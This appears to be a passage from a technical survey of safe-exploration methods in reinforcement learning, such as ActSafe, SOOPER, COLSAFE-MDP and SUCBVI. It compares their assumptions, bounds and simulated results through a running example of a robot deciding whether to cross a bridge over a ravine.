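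During exploration, each pair has an artificial reward that depends only on how uncertain the agent is about it. The formula takes the larger of two terms, one for uncertain transitions and one for uncertain rewards. With the paper's constants the transition term is never the smaller one, so the artificial reward is

$$
\min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{8S\,L}{\max\{1,N(s,a)\}}}\right\},
$$

where $L$ is a logarithm. For the robot with two objectives and a million episodes, $L$ is about 21 and the reward stays at 1 for the first 500 or so visits. Until then, the agent has no more incentive to try a new pair than to repeat one it has already tried 400 times.

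PF-CSTRL keeps each episode safe by mixing an exploring policy with a safe baseline. It computes an upper bound on the exploring policy's cost, capped at $H$, and runs the baseline just often enough to keep the mixture's cost within the budget. Before the robot has any data, the bound is 2, so it can explore with probability $0.1/2 = 0.05$. The exploring policy is uniformly random at first, so the robot crosses the bridge in about one episode out of 40. Unlike SWEET, PF-CSTRL can explore from the first episode because it does not have to confirm from data that the baseline is safe.

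Once the designer has set the weights, the planner compares each objective's value with the best any safe policy could achieve. It then minimises a smoothed version of the largest weighted shortfall. By varying the weights, the designer can obtain every compromise in which no objective could improve without another getting worse.

The guarantee scales worse with the size of the problem than SWEET's. In the same units, its bound on the number of episodes grows as $H^{12}S^4A$, compared with $H^7S^2A$ for SWEET. The bound also has the fourth power of the baseline's slack in its denominator. SWEET's model is also accurate for every reward function, so a planner could use it to compare objectives too, if it knew their reward functions.

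How much violation PF-CSTRL allows depends on what the agent knows at the start:

- If it knows a strictly safe policy and that policy's cost, every policy it runs is safe with high probability.
- If it knows the policy but not its cost, it runs the policy until it has a good enough estimate, and it remains safe throughout. With a million planned episodes, the robot would make about 33,000 trips by road. It would then treat the road's cost as 0.033, although the true cost is zero.
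- If it knows only that a strictly safe policy exists, it goes through the estimation phase with its bounded total violation and is safe afterwards.

In that estimation phase, one learning algorithm chooses policies to lower a weighted sum of the costs, while another shifts the weights towards the constraints the agent is violating most. The phase ends when the average costs to date are far enough below the budget. The agent's new baseline is a random choice among all the policies it has run, which can include unsafe ones as long as the mixture is safe. With constants and logarithms left out, the formula for the length of the phase gives about 29,000 episodes for the robot. The paper contains no experiments.

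### When no state comes up twice

Visit counts are of little use in continuous spaces. A robot arm, for example, hardly ever returns to exactly the same position and speed, so nearly every state-action pair it meets has a count of zero. The agent needs a model that generalises from nearby pairs and estimates how uncertain its predictions are.

One such model is a Gaussian process. The designer chooses a kernel $k(x,x')$, which specifies how strongly the outcomes of two state-action pairs $x$ and $x'$ are related. After the agent has observed $n$ pairs, the variance of its prediction at $x$ is

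$$
\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_n(x)^\top\big(\mathbf{K}_n + \sigma_w^2 I\big)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_n(x) .
$$

Here $\mathbf{k}_n(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the observed pairs, $\mathbf{K}_n$ contains the kernel values among the observed pairs, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the noise variance. The model's standard deviation at $x$, $\sigma_n(x)$, replaces the confidence radius.

Counting visits is the special case where the kernel is 1 for identical pairs and 0 otherwise. The variance after $N$ visits is then $\sigma_w^2/(N+\sigma_w^2)$, so the spread shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, and data on one pair do not reduce the spread for any other. If the kernel value between two bridges is 0.9 instead, unlimited data on one reduce the spread for the other from 1 to $\sqrt{1-0.81} = 0.44$. The robot could learn this much about the second bridge without stepping onto it, provided the kernel is right.

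For large problems, researchers usually replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The disagreement between their predictions serves as the spread. But the predictions can agree and still all be wrong, especially far from the data, so an ensemble does not provide a proven confidence radius.

### ActSafe: expand first, then seek reward

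As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, explore with the spread of a Gaussian process. The agent knows the reward and cost functions and has to learn how states follow one another. It starts with a set of policies that the designer knows to be safe and goes through two stages:

1. In the expansion stage, which has a fixed number of episodes, the agent runs the safe policy that passes through the pairs with the largest total spread. The reward plays no part.
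2. In the exploitation stage, it maximises the reward over the policies it now knows to be safe.

The agent adds a new policy to the safe set if it is close enough to a policy already there. To check, it takes the old policy's cost under the worst plausible model and adds an upper bound on how much the change in actions could raise that cost. The new policy is safe if the sum is within the budget. As the spread of plausible models shrinks, the worst-case costs fall and the agent can accept larger changes.

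The proof assumes that the true dynamics, the costs and the policies are continuous, with known limits on how fast the dynamics and costs can change. It also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the dynamics are smooth in the sense the kernel defines. Under these conditions, every episode is safe with high probability, and the final policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one that the agent can reach in a given number of expansions. The guarantee does not cover safe policies that are not connected to the initial set by a chain of small changes.

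The number of episodes in the bound grows with the sixth power of the episode length. Some of the tests use episodes of 1,000 steps, which makes that factor alone $10^{18}$, so the bound is too large to be useful for those tests.

The practical version differs from the proof in several ways, starting with the safe set. The planner accepts any policy whose cost under the worst plausible model is within the budget, even if it is not close to a known safe policy. As and colleagues describe the resulting set as a subset of the original safe set, but this does not follow from their definitions, because a policy can pass the new test without being close to anything in the old set. The policies that pass are still safe if the true model is among the plausible ones. But the initial safe policies may fail the test, and the new rule does not keep them as a fallback.

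Finding the worst plausible model is also too hard in practice, so in the Gaussian process tests the planner simulates several trajectories, drawing each next state at random from the model's predictions, and uses the highest total cost among them. This is less cautious than the proof requires. If a model is wrong in the same direction at each of 100 steps, the total error can reach 100 times that of one step, whereas independent errors typically add up to about ten times.

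For control from camera images, the agent uses an ensemble and adds the ensemble's disagreement to the cost, with a weight the researchers tune. It solves the constrained problem with LB-SGD, the log-barrier method, whose own guarantee requires unbiased estimates that a learned model cannot provide. In the exploitation stage, the agent is optimistic about reward, but the theorem covers a policy chosen pessimistically.

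The largest departure is a warm-up of 200,000 steps, during which the agent collects data without having to be safe. That is 4 per cent of the five million training steps, but it equals 200 full episodes. According to As and colleagues, an agent could collect such data under supervision. For the robot at the ravine, the warm-up would include the dangerous crossings that safe exploration is supposed to avoid.

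All the tests used simulators. In Safety-Gym, a standard set of navigation tasks, the budget was 25 units of cost per episode.

| Test | Compared with | Safety of ActSafe | Reward of ActSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and cart-pole, Gaussian process, ten episodes | The same method without pessimism; OPAX, which explores without a constraint | No cost during learning; both others incurred costs | Lower than both |
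| Safety-Gym, Point robot, camera images | LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO | Far fewer violations than any of them | Slightly below LAMBDA |
| Safety-Gym, four-legged Doggo robot | The same three | Stayed within the budget | Moderately below LAMBDA, above the others |
| Safety-Gym with rare rewards | A version that seeks only reward | One violation in three tasks | Much higher in all three |
| Humanoid robot walking between poles | OPAX | Far fewer violations | Competitive |

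The tests with rare rewards are the most relevant to coverage, because in them the expansion stage gives the agent a reason to explore before it has found any reward. The Gaussian process tests, which stay closest to the theory, show that pessimism kept the agent safe but reduced the final reward.

On a cart-pole task with rare rewards, the safety constraint helped. ActSafe learned enough to solve the task after a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, the constraint confined ActSafe to a smaller region, which happened to include the states with reward. A constraint that excluded those states would have hindered the agent instead.

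### Falling back on a safe policy in mid-episode

ActSafe may earn very little during its expansion stage. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), drops this stage. It pursues reward from the start and adds a bonus proportional to the spread, so the agent expands its safe set while it learns the task.

SOOPER also differs in how it uses the safe baseline, which the paper calls a prior policy. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the expected cost of taking that action and then following the prior policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the prior policy takes over.

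The agent plans in a simulation based on its learned model. A simulated episode ends when the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore has an incentive to avoid the takeover if it can safely earn more on its own. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one that standard algorithms can solve.

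The assumptions about smoothness and noise resemble ActSafe's, but the prior policy has to meet a stricter requirement than a baseline that is safe from the initial state. From every state, its expected future cost must apparently be no higher than that of the best safe policy. In return, the theorem covers reward during learning as well as at the end. Every episode is safe with high probability, and the regret over $N$ episodes is of order

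$$
\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N ,
$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much information the data could provide about the dynamics. The average loss per episode tends to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than the seventh root of $N$, which requires very smooth dynamics.

In practice, the agent uses an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process and also learns the reward and cost functions. Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR, another method with a backup policy, and with two standard constrained learners, CRPO and Primal-Dual, all starting from the same prior policy. In five simulated tasks where this policy came from a simulator with slightly wrong dynamics, SOOPER stayed within the budget every time and earned at least as much reward as every competitor that also stayed within it. It was also safe when it learned from camera images, and when its prior policy came from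 two million recorded transitions. Wendl and colleagues did not include ActSafe in these comparisons, so we can't tell from them how much the agent gains by dropping the expansion stage.

The researchers also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The prior policy came from a simulator, and the controller chose an action 60 times per second. In five training runs, the car stayed within its budget on average throughout learning and ended with about twice the reward of the prior policy.

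### Small steps and separate bridges

The race car can explore by taking a slightly tighter line around the tyres. Its model already predicts the result fairly well from earlier runs, so the new line's pessimistic cost is only a little higher than the old one's. The data from this run then make the next small change possible.

The robot at the ravine has no such intermediate action. The pessimistic cost of the untried bridge is at least 1 and the budget is 0.1, so under SOOPER's rule the prior policy takes over at the start of every episode and the robot never crosses. A policy that chose the bridge with probability 0.01 would not help, because the rule compares the budget with the cost of the action itself, without weighting that cost by the action's probability.

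More data would not always remove this obstacle. Even if the robot knew that $q = 0.5$, crossing would have an expected cost of 0.5, so the rule would forbid it, and the robot would earn 0.4 instead of the best safe policy's 0.52. The theorem assumes continuous states and actions, so it does not cover this robot. But according to the proof sketch, the prior policy will have to take over less and less often because the best policy is safe. That argument seems to require the best policy to stay within the budget at each action, not only on average over the episode.

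## Constraints that hold at every step

A step-wise constraint rules out even rare crossings, as SOOPER's rule did. Suppose no single action may carry more than a 0.1 risk of falling. A coin toss no longer helps, because stepping onto the bridge still carries risk $q$, and the robot can't rule out that $q$ is 1. The robot may not cross until it learns some other way that $q$ is at most 0.1.

A limit on the risk at each step is not always stricter than a limit over the whole episode. If the limit is 0.1 per step, a robot that crosses ten bridges in an episode, each with a risk of 0.1, obeys it at every step but has only a 35 per cent chance of getting over all ten. Most of the methods below avoid this problem by forbidding the agent to enter any unsafe state, which rules out every bridge with a positive $q$.

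### The safely reachable set

If $q = 0.05$, the limit of 0.1 permits crossing the bridge. A robot that cannot find this out stays on the road and loses 0.6 per episode forever. No algorithm could do better, because the road data would be the same if $q$ were 0.5. Regret against the best safe policy therefore does not measure how good the robot's algorithm is.

A fairer target is the best policy inside the safely reachable set. This set starts with the states that the designer knows to be safe and grows in rounds. A state joins if it meets three conditions:

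1. Data from states already in the set, however plentiful, would be enough to certify that the new state is safe.
2. The agent can get to it through the set.
3. The agent can get back without leaving certified states.

The set is complete when no more states qualify. Its size depends on the environment and on what the agent may assume about it, since stronger assumptions let the agent certify more states.

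A robot starts in a safe meadow, and a marsh separates it from another safe meadow that holds a large reward. If there is no safe way across, even a perfect map would not help. If a firm path one square wide crosses the marsh, a robot with a map could use it, but a robot that can only tell firm ground from mud by stepping on it could not. For a robot without a map, the far meadow is outside the safely reachable set in both cases, but in the second case better prior knowledge would bring it in. Yang and colleagues note that an agent exploring from one safe region will probably stay there unless someone restarts it in another.

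The third condition matters most for an agent that never restarts, such as a rover on Mars. An episodic agent needs only a safe way to finish the episode.

### A guaranteed way back

Many exploration proofs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They call exploration safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random time, a return policy can bring it home with at least a chosen probability, $p_{\text{home}}$. The return probability is an average over the agent's belief, which assigns a probability to each possible transition model of the environment.

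A single return policy has to work for every plausible environment. Suppose a robot can climb into a pit with two tunnels, one leading out and the other into a trap, but does not know which is which. A way out certainly exists, but the robot has only a 0.5 chance of taking it.

Planning with the average of the plausible models is not enough either. Suppose the only way home is through a gate that either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the average model, the gate opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying gets home with probability 1, even though the true probability is 0.5.

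Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for every large environment. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an environment where the agent has to get home past a series of barriers, each with three gates controlled by hidden switches. One switch may open a gate in one barrier and close a gate in another. A way home exists for some setting of the switches only if the puzzle has a solution, and deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is a standard hard problem.

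Their practical method uses a stricter condition that a planner can check. It plans with the average model $\bar P$ but adds a penalty to each pair:

$$
\psi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big\{0,\ P(s'\mid s,a) - \bar P(s'\mid s,a)\big\}\Big] .
$$

The penalty is zero if the agent is sure of the transitions and negative otherwise. For the gate, it is $-0.5$ per attempt. If $v$ is the estimated chance of getting home, then $v = -0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5v$, so $v = 0$. A safe estimate should be below the true value, which is 0.5, but this one is so low that the robot would never go near the gate. Moldovan and Abbeel found the penalty about twice as large as necessary in their grid worlds. Halving it in this example gives $v = 0.5$, the true value.

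The planner first finds the return policy with the highest penalised chance of getting home. It then finds the policy with the largest exploration bonus among those that keep this chance at or above $p_{\text{home}}$.

In the grid-world tests, each square had a random height from 1 to 5. The agent could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of the squares around it. The safe explorer uncovered more of these grids than the unsafe explorers because they dropped into pits and got stuck. A simulated rover on a map of Mars gave a similar result over 15,000 steps. The table shows how much of its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, the rover removed.

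| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover without a constraint soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to meet the 0.98 level only in the average model did equally badly. The paper gives a single figure for each level, so part of the advantage at 0.70 may be luck. The guarantee covers only one plan, but in the printed algorithm the rover replans after each step and treats its current position as home, so small risks of getting stranded can accumulate.

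Moldovan and Abbeel argue that safety is a property of policies, not of sets of states. If an action strands the agent with probability 0.01, taking it once is safe at the 0.98 level, but an agent that takes it 200 times has only a 13 per cent chance of not being stranded. A fixed list of safe states can't express this difference. The safely reachable set avoids this problem only if "safe" means no risk at all, or if something else limits how often the agent takes each risk.

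### Certifying a place from its neighbours

A way back is useful only if the agent can recognise safe states before it reaches them. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) study an agent that knows exactly where each action leads but not how safe each state is, the reverse of the robot's situation at the ravine. Each state $s$ has a safety value $g(s)$, which must be at least $h$, and the agent gets a noisy measurement of it on every visit. The key assumption is that neighbouring states are similarly safe, with $g$ changing by at most a known constant $L$ per unit of distance.

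Their algorithm, COLSAFE-MDP, estimates $g(s)$ by averaging the measurements taken within a distance $\lambda$. With equal weights and $N$ such measurements, the confidence radius is

$$
\beta(s) = L\lambda + \frac{\varsigma}{N}\sqrt{2(1+N)\ln\frac{2S\sqrt{1+N}}{\delta}} ,
$$

where $\varsigma$ is the noise level. The second term shrinks with more data. The first does not, because measurements taken elsewhere may differ from the value at $s$.

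The agent keeps a pessimistic set and an optimistic set of states. A state $s$ enters the pessimistic set if the agent can reach it and return, and if the lower confidence bound on the safety value of some certified state $s'$ is at least $h + L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$. The agent moves only within this set. The optimistic set uses the upper confidence bound instead, so it contains states that further measurements might certify. A state outside the optimistic set may still be safe but impossible to certify from where the agent is, because the definition allows for safety to fall between neighbours but not to rise. The paper describes these states as unsafe with high probability, which does not follow from the definition.

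Exploration repeats three steps:

1. The agent finds the certified states from which one action leads into the optimistic set but outside the pessimistic one.
2. It goes to the one with the widest confidence interval and takes a measurement. If there are none, it picks from all certified states.
3. It updates both sets, and stops when every certified state's interval is at most $2\bar\beta$ wide, where $\bar\beta$ is a chosen accuracy above $L\lambda$.

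After that, it pursues reward inside the pessimistic set. With high probability the agent never enters an unsafe state, and exploration ends within $D S N_{\bar\beta}$ moves, where $D$ is the longest trip between certified states and $N_{\bar\beta}$ is the number of measurements needed to reduce the radius to $\bar\beta$. In a test with 400 states, $L = 0.08$, $\lambda = 1$, $\varsigma = 0.04$ and $\delta = 0.05$, an accuracy of 0.1 requires 97 measurements per state. If the longest trip is 38 moves, the bound is about 1.5 million moves. This is a worst case because each measurement also informs the estimates for nearby states.

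The final policy earns at most $2\bar\beta/(1-\gamma)$ less than the best policy inside the safe space, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same accuracy, and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 20 out of a possible 100. More data could not lower the bound below 16, because $\bar\beta$ must exceed $L\lambda = 0.08$.

The fixed term also limits how far the set can grow. If neighbouring squares are one unit apart, the agent needs a margin of 0.08 for its own error and another 0.08 for the step to the next square. Slopes above 29 degrees are unsafe in the paper's Mars simulation, so with these margins the rover can expand the set only from squares where it estimates a slope below about 21.5 degrees.

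Murali and colleagues compared COLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP, an earlier method that uses Gaussian processes. On random 20 × 20 grids, both stayed safe and found similar rewards. COLSAFE-MDP needed more iterations but much less computing time. In the Mars test, COLSAFE-MDP explored in 0.79 seconds and never entered an unsafe state, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and entered an unsafe state once.

The headline claim that COLSAFE-MDP found nearly three times as many safe states as SNO-MDP is doubtful. The paper reports 1,979 certified states against 674, but the map has only 40 × 40 = 1,600 squares, and a sixth of them are unsafe. SNO-MDP also used a rule that ends exploration early once the best plan no longer leads outwards, so its smaller set was partly intended.

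### When the agent may slip

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends certification by neighbours to random movement with known probabilities, such as that of a rover that may slip off course on sand. Its planner first lists the states that a Gaussian process certifies as safe. It then keeps only the states from which some chain of actions might lead back to the old safe set with no chance of leaving the list. Other states may have relied on a deleted state for their return, so the planner repeats the check until the list stops shrinking.

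The agent needs only a nonzero chance of getting back, because it can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 and a failed attempt leaves the agent on the list, the probability of 500 failures in a row is below 0.7 per cent. The agent may head for a new state only if every state it might slip into is also on the list.

In the grid tests, an action moved the robot to the intended square with probability 0.35 and otherwise to one of two diagonal squares. The comparison method planned as if movement were certain, although it could replan at every step.

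| Test | Runs per method | Unsafe runs: comparison | Unsafe runs: Safe Stochastic Explorer | Reached the goal: comparison | Reached the goal: Safe Stochastic Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 80 | 65% | 0% | 35% | 100% |
| Continuous positions | 425 | 49.8% | 6.8% | 41.8% | 70.4% |
| Arm pushing objects, simulated | 55 | 50.9% | 0% | 36.4% | 76.4% |

The versions for continuous positions and for objects drop the guarantee that the agent can return. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures with continuous positions to badly chosen settings of the Gaussian process. They also tried narrowing the confidence intervals whenever the agent found nowhere new to go, which raised the success rate with continuous positions to 88.5 per cent and the share of unsafe runs to 9.9 per cent. Relaxing a safety rule because the agent is stuck is odd, but a designer may prefer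 it to a robot that stops halfway.

### Learning by analogy

The object test needs a different kind of similarity. A robot arm must push past containers of unknown weight without tipping them over. Each push moves a container, so data based only on positions on the table would soon be useless. Shinde and colleagues instead describe the arm's position relative to the container, so a push from the left at a given height counts as the same situation wherever the container stands.

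Two state-action pairs can be analogous in this way even if they are far apart. The designer has to specify how the next states of one pair correspond to those of the other, and how much the matched transition probabilities can differ. If the L1 distance between the matched distributions is at most $\Delta$, and the agent knows the first pair's transitions to within $\beta$, then it knows the second pair's to within $\beta + \Delta$ before trying that pair.

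This would allow the robot onto the bridge. Suppose there is a practice bridge, built the same way, over a shallow pond where falls are harmless, and its chance of collapse differs from the real bridge's chance, $q$, by at most 0.02. If the robot falls on 5 per cent of its practice crossings, it must estimate that rate to within 0.03 to show that $q$ is at most 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality this takes 2,050 practice crossings, compared with 738 if the bridges were identical. If the two chances could differ by more than 0.05, no amount of practice would be enough.

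Moldovan and Abbeel also consider it critical that an agent can learn about state-action pairs before visiting them. Their rover does this with sensors that measure the height of ground it has not yet driven on.

### A model and a safe region that improve each other

In the methods of Murali, Shinde and their colleagues, the agent knows how it moves and must learn which places are safe. Yang and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the agent knows which states are unsafe but not exactly where its actions lead. For each state-action pair, an uncertain model lists all the next states that are still possible. An agent can stay safe forever inside a feasible zone, which is a set of pairs where every state is safe and every possible next state also belongs to a pair in the set.

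The agent can collect data only inside its zone. Yang and colleagues prove that to enlarge the largest zone a model allows, the agent has to rule out possible next states for some state-action pair outside that zone. Data from inside the zone can rule them out only if the environment has some kind of continuity. Yang and colleagues assume that the next states of two pairs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the pairs.

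Safe equilibrium exploration (SEE) alternates between computing the largest feasible zone under the current model and exploring that zone to refine the model, removing every next state that contradicts the data or the continuity assumption. A better model allows a larger zone, which provides more data for improving the model. The process ends at an equilibrium, where neither the model nor the zone can improve the other. Removing every impossible next state is NP-hard, so the practical algorithm uses a simpler test that may miss some of them.

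The zone reached at equilibrium may still be smaller than the true maximum safe zone. In three simulated tasks, SEE never broke a constraint, and the table shows how much of the true maximum zone it found.

| Task | Iterations | Share of the true maximum zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a point mass pushed along a line) | 8 | 100% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 95.8% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52.1% |

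For the pendulum, Yang and colleagues can't tell whether the simpler test limited exploration or whether no safe method could have gone further. Exploration also depends on what the agent knows at the start. In the double integrator, the agent initially knew the exact transitions near the resting position, and without that knowledge it found only 0.04 per cent of the zone.

Yang and colleagues assume that a run can start in any state, so their agent doesn't need a route back. A robot that always starts at the same place may be unable to reach some of the state-action pairs in its zone.

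### When the similarity assumption is false

Suppose a rover using COLSAFE-MDP has shown that its square is at least 0.2 above the safety threshold. With $L = 0.08$, it can certify as safe everything up to 2.5 squares away. If there is a crevasse two squares away, the rover will certify that square and may drive in without any warning in its data. The guarantee of safety with probability $1-\delta$ accounts for unlucky measurements but assumes that $L$ is correct. Gaussian processes have the same weakness. Shinde and colleagues warn that an overly long length scale, which makes distant states look too similar, can lead to unsafe actions.

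Setting $L$ too high is safe but can stop exploration almost entirely. The true $L$ of the double integrator is 1.73. SEE found the whole zone with $L$ at 1.73 or 1.90, but only 1.08 per cent of it at 2.00. The integer grid probably explains part of this drop. When the agent knows one pair's next state, the next state of a pair one unit away could be any of nine grid points if $L$ is 1.73 or 1.90, but any of 13 if $L$ is 2.00.

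Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high $L$ and lowering it until a reasonable solution appears, though never below the true value. But the agent cannot safely tell when $L$ has reached that value. Two observed transitions that differ too much can show that $L$ is too low, but consistent transitions inside the zone cannot prove that it is high enough outside, so a designer who lowers $L$ until the robot explores enough is choosing the assumption for convenience.

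Yang and colleagues point out that an agent with a wrong model stays safe as long as the worst outcome it considers possible is at least as bad as the real one. But checking this for an untried state-action pair requires knowing the real outcome.

For the robot at the ravine, the similarity assumption alone would determine whether the bridge is certified. If the road has no risk and is one unit from the bridge, setting $L = 0.1$ certifies the bridge immediately, but only because it assumes that $q$ is at most 0.1.

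### Accepting a limited amount of harm

An agent without such an assumption, or without any known safe action, cannot avoid all violations. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, therefore limit their total. Each state has an unknown cost $c(s)$, which should not exceed a threshold $\tau$, and the total violation over $K$ episodes is

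$$
\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\{0,\ c(s_h^k) - \tau\} .
$$

A cheap step can't offset an expensive one, either within an episode or across episodes.

The SUCBVI algorithm first treats every state as safe. It marks a state as unsafe once the lower end of the confidence interval for its cost is above $\tau$. Then it works backwards from the end of the episode and marks every state in which each action has led, at least once, to a marked state. This catches states that are not yet harmful but no longer have a safe way out, such as a car approaching a wall too fast to stop. In the remaining states, the planner optimistically picks the best action that has never led to a marked state.

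Suppose the robot's "fallen" state has a cost of 1 and $\tau = 0.1$. If the robot knows these costs, it crosses the bridge until its first fall and then never again. If it has to learn from noisy measurements that falling is harmful, the paper's radius requires 33 falls for $K = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$. That takes about 66 crossings if $q = 0.5$ and 660 if $q = 0.05$.

With $T = KH$ steps in total, the violation is at most of order $\sqrt{ST} + S^2AH^2$, ignoring logarithms. The first term comes from the visits the agent needs to detect that a state is unsafe. If a state's cost exceeds the threshold by $g$, detection takes about $1/g^2$ visits, and each visit adds $g$ to the violation, so the state contributes about $1/g$. Slightly unsafe states contribute the most because the agent can keep visiting them without detecting the excess. With $T/S$ visits to each state, the agent can miss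 an excess of about $\sqrt{S/T}$, which adds up to $\sqrt{ST}$ over $T$ steps. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some fixed amount, the total violation stops growing with $T$, apart from logarithms.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a violation below order $\sqrt{ST}$ or a regret below order $\sqrt{HST}$ in every environment. SUCBVI matches the first bound at large $T$. Its regret scales with $S$ and $T$ as in the second bound but has extra factors of $A$ and $H$.

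A second algorithm, SRF-UCRL, explores without a reward under the same kind of constraint. Its violation during exploration is also of order $\sqrt{ST}$. Afterwards it can compute a policy for any reward function that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and violates the constraint by at most $\varepsilon$. The number of samples grows as

$$
\left(\frac{S^2AH^2}{\varepsilon} + \frac{H^4SA}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right) .
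$$

For small $\varepsilon$ and large $S$, this is about $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, only $H$ times the minimum that Ridel and Cohen established for the unconstrained case. SWEET's requirement grows rapidly as the slack shrinks, whereas SRF-UCRL needs no slack because its agent may break the constraint while it explores.

These bounds describe the hardest environments of a given size. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, study what makes a particular environment easy or hard. They represent safety as a graph that keeps an action only if its cost is within the threshold and every possible next state still has a safe action. Their algorithm, SVAE, learns this graph while it plans. Ignoring logarithmic factors, SVAE's regret bound is the sum of a reward term, a safety term and a fixed term of order $S^2AH^2$.

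The reward term is of order $\sqrt{SAHW}$, where $W$ is the smaller of two variances. The first is $K$ times $\mathrm{Var}^*$, the largest variance in total reward under any safe policy. The second is the sum over all episodes of the variance the agent encounters before its first unsafe action in each. The safety term is of order $S\sqrt{AH^3M}$, where $M$ is the smaller of $K$ and $\mathcal{C}$, which measures how hard it is to rule out the unsafe actions.

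A constraint can therefore make part of the learning easier. Once a zero-risk rule excludes the bridge, the robot's only safe route always earns 0.4, so $\mathrm{Var}^* = 0$ and the reward term vanishes. Only the difficulty of finding out that the bridge is unsafe remains. In a larger environment with ten states, four actions, ten steps and ten million episodes, the reward term is about 316,000 if the total reward varies as much as it can, and about 11,000 if the variance is 0.03. But if the unsafe actions are very hard to identify, the safety term alone reaches two million. Zuo and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that no algorithm can avoid depending on both the variance and the difficulty of identifying unsafe actions.

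SVAE's violation is of order $H\sqrt{SAK} + S^2AH^2$. When the gap between unsafe costs and the threshold is fixed and positive, the violation grows only polylogarithmically. The leading term is larger than SUCBVI's by a factor of $\sqrt{AH}$, but SVAE handles costs that depend on the action and the step as well as the state.

### Reversible and irreversible harm

The right approach depends mostly on what happens after the first fall. Suppose the limit on the risk of each crossing is again 0.1, and $q$ is either 0.05 or 0.5, with equal probability. A robot that must have certification stays on the road and, if $q = 0.05$, gives up 6,000 units of reward over 10,000 episodes. A robot that is allowed some violations tries the bridge. If $q = 0.5$, it stops after about 40 crossings and about 20 falls, once it has established that the risk is above 0.1.

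On average, trying the bridge gains about 3,000 units but causes ten falls that the limit would have forbidden, so it is worthwhile if each fall does less than about 300 units of harm. That may well be true for a delivery robot that someone can lift out of the ravine and repair. The harm may also be small enough when a battery is drained too fast or a radio briefly transmits above its power limit.

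If the first fall destroys the robot, a bound on the total violation helps no more than the coin toss did. Of the two choices, only certification is then acceptable, even though it may leave the robot on the road forever. The designer can still enlarge the safely reachable set by other means, such as surveying the bridge, fitting a better sensor or providing a practice site.

Certification still leaves a risk of irreversible harm because it depends on the assumed $L$, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability that $L$ is wrong. A designer should therefore set $L$ by the steepest change the terrain could plausibly contain, not the typical one, and accept slower exploration.

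Many tasks involve both kinds of harm, and each kind can have its own rule. A Mars rover could have a limit on total wheel slip and wasted energy while it learns, and a separate rule against driving onto any slope before certifying that it won't tip over there.
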